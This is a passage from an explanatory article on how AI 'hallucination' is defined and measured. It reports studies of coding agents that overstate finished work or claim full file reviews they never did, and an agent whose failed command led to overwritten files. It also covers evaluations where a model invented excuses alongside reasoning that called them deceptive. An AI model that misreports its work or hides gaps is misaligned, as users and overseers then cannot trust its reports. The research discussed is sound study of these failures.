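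In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 misread what was directly visible in 0.4% of cases but got 25.3% of the questions about causes and consequences wrong. Longer thinking did not reliably help with these questions. It raised Opus 4.6's error rate on them from 20.1% to 25.2%, although it slightly improved the model's reading of visible objects.

Because the researchers control the world, they can change the view or add a conflicting source while keeping everything else the same. When they presented the gridworlds as maps drawn in text characters instead of lists of objects, GPT-4o's error rate doubled, from 6.8% to 13.6%. In chess, they added a one-line code for the position, but with two pieces swapped so that it conflicted with the board. The policy was to treat the board as correct, and GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%.

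Comparisons between thinking and ordinary models are less informative because thinking models could use about 16,000 tokens, while the others could use only 256. GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of the chess questions wrong without thinking, but this may only be because it had too few tokens to work out the answers.

HalluWorld also departs from the definition it is based on, because its hallucination rate is the share of answers that are not correct. If the right answer is "cannot determine" and a model guesses that a file exists, the guess counts as a hallucination even if the file is there, although it would be a true claim under the definition. The rate and the definition agree only if the tester reads a definite answer as also claiming that the evidence settles the question. That reading is sensible, but it treats every answer as including a claim about the view, which the definition doesn't require.

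The command-line questions also depend partly on a model's judgment, because GPT-5.4 wrote them from records of the file system and rated whether each had a clear answer.

### Reports of work that never happened

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page reports that the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent did not detect the failure. It moved the files as if the folder existed, and the moves overwrote all but one of them. As in the Submit button example, the agent acted on a false assumption about its environment, but the consequences here were worse.

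Other false claims appear in the report an agent writes when it finishes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every database command because each began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but the change did not do what the report claimed.

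Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real sessions with coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated the success of the task. Unfaithful claims include those that go beyond what the agent's records establish, and Yang and colleagues note that this does not prove them false, so the 37% is not a rate of false statements. For example, if an agent tests half of a feature and then reports that the feature works, it may well work. Under the general definition, that claim could be true, false or unknown.

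*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler check. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). The researchers then looked at the log of tool calls to see which files the agent had opened. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the log.

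The 12 models left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they reported in those cases, with results for four models that each did 100 runs.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
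| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| All 12 models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from hallucination. They describe hallucination as a conflict with the input or with knowledge of the world, and they check for overclaiming by comparing the agent's claims with its tool records. Liu and colleagues include logs in the reference world, so under their formula an agent's false claim to have read every file is a hallucination.

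Silence is harder to classify. An agent that reviews half the files and doesn't mention the rest may not have made any false claim. If testers count only explicit claims, Grok-4.6 hallucinated in 8 runs and Fable 5 in 39. If they also count silence, because a reader will assume that the review was complete, the totals are 62 for Grok and 40 for Fable. Which model hallucinates more often therefore depends on whether testers treat silence as a claim.

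Research agents make similar errors with numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which about 80% of the cases inspected had fabricated or invalidated experimental results. It criticizes earlier studies for grouping numbers that no experiment produced with real results assigned to the wrong experiment or measure. Both are false claims under the general definition, but they need different corrections, because a misassigned result only has to be moved to the right row.

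### When a false report is deception

A human employee who claimed to have read files they had never opened would probably be lying. Whether an agent that does this is lying depends partly on how we define deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception by its effect, as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs. They therefore classify hallucination as "behavioral" deception, and reserve "strategic" deception for output that a model selects because misleading someone serves a goal.

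Most other definitions distinguish deception from hallucination. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does so without mentioning intent, because it is unclear how far the idea applies to language models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the listener to accept. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model considers false.

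By these stricter standards, the log in the file-review test is not enough to show deception. It proves that the claim is false and shows that the agent had access to the correct information. But agents can misread their own histories, as the one that messaged the wrong colleague did. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which gives rules for labelling deceptive replies, excludes ordinary mistakes and warns that a contradiction alone is not sufficient evidence.

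The model's written reasoning can provide better evidence. If it lists the unread files and then plans to hide them, it probably didn't make an honest mistake. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini a piece of code, asked for its result and insisted that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They argue that when an ordinary model falsely claims to have done such a task, it can be unclear whether it hallucinated or deceived, but a reasoning model's written reasoning often reveals intentional deception.

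A model's written reasoning can also be ambiguous. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 had to report a refrigerator's temperature and invented a "backup refrigerator" and a temperature for it. Taken alone, this could be an ordinary fabrication. In other cases, Apollo found similar excuses next to reasoning that explicitly described the action as deceptive.

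Testers can also change the circumstances and see whether the false claim persists. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that its owner has a false belief, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

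For the file review, a tester could tell the agent in some runs that the user will check the log, and in others that a partial review is acceptable. If the false claims disappeared only when the agent expected a check, that would suggest it was considering what the user would find out. If they continued in every run, the agent may simply have learned to end reviews by saying they are complete. Even the first result would not be conclusive, since a model could have learned to respond to the word "log" without considering what anyone believes. Shi and colleagues list two other kinds of evidence: whether stated intentions match later actions, and whether signals inside the network show that the model represents the claim as false.

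A model can also state something it knows to be false without any plan of its own to deceive. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 follows system prompt instructions to assert such claims more often than other recent Claude models do. Smith and colleagues would call this strategic deception only if the model was trying to create a false belief to achieve something. It isn't a mistake about the world either, but the general definition still counts it as a hallucination because the claim is false.

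### Causes and unknown claims

That result conflicts with how Liu and colleagues explain their definition. They write that it covers only errors in a model's picture of the world. They exclude planning errors and "incentive" errors, in which a model may know that it is uncertain but answers confidently because of its training or prompt. The guessed birthdays that Kalai and colleagues attribute partly to test scoring would be incentive errors. But the formula doesn't include the cause of an error, so a wrong guess counts as a hallucination regardless of why the model made it.

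The paper is inconsistent on this point. In discussing chess, Liu and colleagues write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the board could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements from partial information. They also describe hallucination in terms of the world that an output assumes. The formula makes sense on that reading, because a tester can check the world a reply describes but usually can't check what the model "believes". But then guesses and lies also count as hallucinations, and the paper can't exclude incentive errors.

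The definition covers reasoning errors in the same way. The step from 2x = 8 to x = 3 implies a claim that is false in any reference world that includes arithmetic, so a calculation error is a hallucination. A bad inference may not count if its conclusion isn't false. Suppose a model concludes that Ana is a nurse because she speaks Spanish and so do the clinic's nurses. That conclusion is unknown, not false. A tester could catch the error only by treating "it follows that Ana is a nurse" as a separate claim.

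The "unknown" category causes more trouble because some invented claims fall into it and so aren't counted as hallucinations. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film. The model names a capital and adds that the country has two million people. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital, so the claim about the capital is false. The claim about the population is only unknown, although the model made up both. Huang and colleagues would call the population claim a fabrication because it can't be verified.

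A tester can avoid this by declaring the reference complete, as Liu and colleagues did with the TechCorp article. That works well for Python packages, but a real court decision or scholarly paper missing from the catalogue would then count as a hallucination.

The number of hallucinations the formula counts among the five faulty replies about the clinic depends on these choices, though it never counts the English sentence. If the reference is the clinic's note plus arithmetic, and the tester does not treat the note as complete, only the 320 patients and the 20% growth count as hallucinations. If the reference also includes facts about the world, the wrong founding date is a third hallucination, and the invented study is a fourth if the tester can establish that it doesn't exist.

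### Objections and the stated limits

One of the three rival views Liu and colleagues answer is that hallucination is mainly a problem of confidence, which a model could avoid by abstaining when unsure. They give the example of an agent whose picture of a web page is missing a real Submit button. If the agent is well calibrated, it may report that it is uncertain how to finish, but the task still fails. The example shows that abstaining doesn't correct the agent's picture of the page. But by their own definition the failure isn't a hallucination, because the agent makes no false claim.

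Liu and colleagues agree that better retrieval helps by giving models the right documents, which they explain as a change to the view. Some think it would solve the problem, but a model may still misread a document or follow the wrong one when two conflict. Retrieval also can't supply an answer that the model has to infer, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

The remaining practical objection is that a shared definition may be unnecessary, because summaries, factual answers and agents already have their own tests and remedies. Liu and colleagues respond that a common structure helps to predict which remedies will carry over. Retrieval should help when the reference consists of documents, but not much when it is the state of a running program. Their own benchmark partly supports the objection. Kimi K2.6 was wrong on 9% of the gridworld questions and 57% of the command-line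 questions, so even with the same definition, the hallucination rate in one setting would have been a poor guide to the rate in the other. Liu and colleagues conclude from such results that different hallucinations reflect distinct failures and not a single underlying ability.

They also acknowledge that the definition leaves several decisions to the tester, who has to break a reply into claims and preserve any hedges. A claim such as "X is likely true" falls outside the definition unless the model makes it specific enough to test, for example by giving a probability. When sources disagree, choosing which to follow may be subjective.

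Open-ended questions are the hardest case, because no complete description of the real world exists to check the answers against. Liu and colleagues recommend using a limited reference with a fixed version, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and accept that the test then measures consistency with that source instead of absolute truth. With a snapshot from September 2023, the correct host of the latest Summer Olympics is Tokyo, and a model that names Paris has hallucinated.

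## Usage today and the proposals to replace the word

A definition that lets the tester choose the reference is useful only if the tester says which one they chose. Researchers often mean different things by "hallucination", and a shrinking share of papers on the subject define the term.

### Four audits of the research

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, covered the widest range of fields. They searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and found 3,753 records, of which 333 gave a definition or relied on one from another paper. The definitions differed even within a single field. Translation researchers described hallucinated output as "fluent but irrelevant" in one paper and "fluent but inadequate" in another. These aren't equivalent, because an inadequate translation can still be about the right subject.

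Their sample is probably a better guide to academic writing in general than to AI research. Most of the searches used the phrase "AI hallucination", which AI researchers have little reason to write out in full, and only 40 of the records came from arXiv. The search also ended ten months after ChatGPT's release. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions from before that release outside computer science.

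*Confidently Nonsensical?* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) examined 103 publications on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to Kim and colleagues, it found that the proportion of papers that explicitly define hallucination has fallen steadily since 2021, and that about 40% of the practitioners preferred the word "fabrication".

Human evaluation has the same problem. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, by Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, surveyed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people evaluated hallucinations, and found that definitions, terms and procedures varied substantially.

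The most recent audit, by Kim and colleagues in October 2026, covers 91 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. All of them deal with text and have "hallucination" in the title. The papers define it in four ways:

| Definition | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factually incorrect output, however confident | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a supplied text | 21% |
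| Output that is logically inconsistent within one reply | 4% |

Kim and colleagues also report that only 23% of the papers treat detecting hallucinations as different from estimating a model's uncertainty. This figure is probably too low because it leaves out every paper with one of the last two definitions, even those that make the distinction. "Hallucinated but Factual!", the paper by Cao and colleagues on true additions to summaries, is one of those left out. Among the papers with the first two definitions, the share is about 31%.

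They then surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. This does not show that the 23 accept Kim and colleagues' definition, because "uncertainty" in the survey included both what a model expresses in words and what software estimates, for example from token probabilities. An author could agree that a low probability is not an error and still count a wrong date that the model hedged as a hallucination.

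The researchers also chose the features they considered most important for sorting hallucinations into types. Nineteen picked whether the model lacks knowledge or misapplies it, and 18 picked the cause of the error. Few picked the type of task. The researchers would therefore like to classify errors by features that a reader usually can't see in the reply.

### Definitions outside the laboratory

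Journalists, standards bodies and dictionaries have not settled on the same wording. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI. The term covers false content that a system presents confidently, as well as output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier.

Many journalists follow the Associated Press (AP) style guide. In the AP Stylebook's *AI* entries, AP tells writers who use "hallucination" to describe it as a problem with technology that produces "falsehoods or inaccurate or illogical information". AP adds that some people in the field prefer "confabulation" or simpler terms that don't invite comparison with mental illness.

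The table applies five definitions to the faulty replies about the clinic, assuming that the model states each one without a hedge.

| Source | Term | What it covers | Clinic replies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Confabulation | Confident false content, departures from the prompt, self-contradiction | All five |
| AP Stylebook | Hallucination | Falsehoods, inaccurate or illogical information | Four |
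| Cambridge Dictionary | Hallucinate | False information | Four |
| Dictionary.com | Hallucinate | False information presented as fact, contrary to what the user intended | Four |
| Müller and colleagues | Hallucination | Fluent output that is incorrect, weakly grounded, incoherent or misleading | Four |

Only NIST's definition counts the English sentence as a hallucination, because the user had asked for Spanish. The other four definitions agree about the clinic but not about every case. If a model uses bad logic to reach the correct conclusion that Ana is a nurse, the reply fits AP's word "illogical" but not Cambridge's "false information." Dictionary.com's definition refers to the user's intention, so it excludes the fable that a Brazilian lawyer intentionally wrote with ChatGPT.

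AI companies also use the word inconsistently. OpenAI's 2023 announcement about maths training called logical mistakes "hallucinations", while its 2025 summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues defined hallucinations as plausible but false statements.

The last definition in the table comes from Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. They built a ten-item questionnaire for users to rate how reliable a model's output seemed. In a supervised test, 193 people wrote prompts meant to provoke hallucinations and then rated the replies. On a scale from −1 to +1, factual accuracy scored 0.34, the ease of verifying sources 0.18, and the absence of deceptive presentation 0.09. So people were more bothered by poor sourcing and misleading presentation than by factual errors. Users also rate whether the model responds to correction, which is useful to know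 but has little to do with whether a given claim is false. Müller and colleagues stress that the scores measure users' perceptions, not a hallucination rate.

### Complaints about the word

In August 2026, someone on Bluesky asked AP to ban "hallucinate" from news about AI, calling it an "inaccurate, industry-friendly term". PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reported the exchange and said that AP did not seem ready to change its position yet but seemed open to revisiting the question.

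The request combines two complaints, and other critics combine more, though each complaint could be right even if the others were wrong. *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, a 2025 essay from United Nations University, argues that the word makes errors sound mysterious, encourages people to think of AI as a flawed human mind, and lets companies avoid responsibility. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List*, which recommends replacements for technology terms, objects that "hallucinate" gives software human traits, helps companies evade responsibility, and stigmatizes people with mental illness.

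#### That it humanizes software

In 2023, Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* announced AP's advice to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems. AP repeated the advice in September 2026, in a post saying that these systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". The advice is not fully consistent with AP's entry on generative AI, which allows "hallucination" if the writer explains it.

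Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collected objections to the September post from people at three AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style guide should make such confident metaphysical statements. Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that AI systems clearly do think and understand. Neither objection gives much support for using "hallucinate", because a system could think without having false perceptions.

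Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made the more relevant point that people routinely use mental words without meaning them literally. Computers have had "memory" for decades, and few people conclude that a laptop remembers things as they do. This is a good reply, but unlike a memory chip, a chatbot converses in the first person, so readers may take the metaphor more literally.

Critics also disagree about what harm the metaphor does. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November 2026 opinion piece for journalists, Davis argues that humanizing language can exaggerate the threats from AI. The person who wrote to AP thought "hallucinate" was too favorable to the industry. Both effects are possible, since the same word may alarm some readers and reassure others.

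#### That it excuses the maker

The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the word makes plain errors sound like quirks of the system. The Inclusive Naming Initiative points out that programmers call other software failures bugs. It argues that when companies excuse a model for "hallucinating", they neither learn why it failed nor take responsibility.

But people can use the word and still blame the maker. Kalai and colleagues call the errors hallucinations and attribute them partly to how developers train and test their models. A company can also try to shift the blame without using the word. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available after booking, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages.

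Neither the Inclusive Naming Initiative nor United Nations University offers evidence that readers blame companies less when an article says "hallucination" instead of "error". An experiment could test this by giving two groups news stories that differ only in that word.

#### That it stigmatizes illness

According to Maleki and colleagues, Østergaard and colleagues argued in a psychiatry journal that the metaphor links faults in AI with a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, and so may undermine efforts to reduce stigma. This objection is a reason to choose another word even if everyone agreed on what "hallucination" meant, but it does not help decide whether an ignored instruction or a bad calculation counts as one.

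### The main replacements

"Confabulation" has the most official support, since NIST uses it. It describes someone who produces a false account without intending to deceive, so it fits a chatbot that makes up a birthday better than a word about perception does. However, as Maleki and colleagues point out, it too is associated with mental health conditions. It also implies a gap in memory, whereas a model that misreads 300 patients as 320 has the right number in its input. For reasons like these, Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" only for errors that persist however the question is worded. Farquhar and colleagues had already given "confabulation" a different technical sense, so using it for all errors would add a third.

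**Fabrication** is plain English and has no clinical meaning. It describes an invented court case or study well, but it is less apt when a real organization is given the wrong founding date. It also suggests intent, which could even strengthen the impression of a humanlike mind.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) propose replacing "hallucination" with **bullshit**. They take the word from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which is meant to hide the truth. They argue that language models are indifferent to truth in this sense, so that even their true statements are true only by accident. In their view, "hallucination" wrongly suggests that a model tries to perceive the world and fails.

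One objection to the term "bullshit" is that models are not wholly indifferent to the truth. Müller and colleagues cite research in which larger models estimated their chances of being right reasonably well on multiple-choice questions. A defender of the term could answer that a model can carry information about the truth without caring about it.

The more practical difficulty is that the argument applies to all of a model's output. If a correct answer is as much bullshit as a wrong one, a clinic can't use the word to identify which patient counts need correcting. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* prefers "hallucination", because someone who hallucinates a deer in the road believes it is there and isn't bullshitting. But the column goes on to call every word from a language model a hallucination, most of which happen to be true, and used that way "hallucination" doesn't separate wrong answers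 from correct ones either.

The term **mirage** implies that false output is a predictable result of training data and engineering, not a mental breakdown. A mirage is an effect of light that can fool a healthy observer, so the word attributes the mistake to the reader rather than the machine. It suits a fluent false sentence that a reader believes, but not the Gemini CLI incident, in which the user would have lost the files whether or not anyone believed the agent's account.

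**Undesirable output**, a term Emily Bender and Nanna Inie proposed in 2026, implies nothing about what happens inside the model and makes clear that the label depends on what somebody wanted. It would cover the English sentence about the clinic, but also an insult, a leaked telephone number or working instructions for a weapon. Most of these have nothing to do with truth or with a source, so a rate of undesirable output would combine more kinds of failure than even the broadest hallucination rates do.

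Maleki and colleagues also favour "stochastic parroting", a phrase for repeating patterns in training data without understanding them. They recommend it to describe why models fabricate facts. It has the same problem as "bullshit" as a name for errors, since a model could also repeat a true sentence without understanding it.

### Whether a new word would be clearer

The remaining complaint is that "hallucination" is too vague. Unlike the others, it directly concerns how errors are classified, because two testers who use the word differently will count different errors. Renaming the same collection of failures would not solve that problem. NIST, for example, changed the word but still grouped false statements with departures from the prompt, much as Huang and colleagues do under "hallucination".

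The proposed alternatives have the same problems. In the literature that Maleki and colleagues reviewed, one definition of "fabrication" was text that is cogent but not necessarily true, which would include many correct answers. At least four entries in their list of alternative terms come from papers that didn't define the term. United Nations University asks for technical accuracy in place of "psychiatric poetry", but one of the terms it suggests, "model confabulation", is also psychiatric. Its essay also claims that models have no inherent way to say "I don't know", although many now decline a large share of difficult questions.

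More specific words help if people use them for different kinds of error. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's replacements include "factual error", "distortion" and "false positive", all offered for the same definition, information with "no basis in fact". Using them as synonyms would hide the differences between them. "Distortion" suits the summary with the wrong date for the Ebola vaccine, but not an invented study, which doesn't distort anything. "False positive" suits a program that detects a fork where there is only a plate.

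Another approach is to keep the word but revise the categories. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Van Deemter (2024) examined existing classifications of hallucination and omission in programs that write text from data, and proposed a synthesis based on logic. This addresses vagueness more directly than a new label would because it changes the rules for classifying each case.

A new label would not make published rates easier to interpret either. If Artificial Analysis renamed its hallucination rate a "confabulation rate", readers would still need to look up its denominator.
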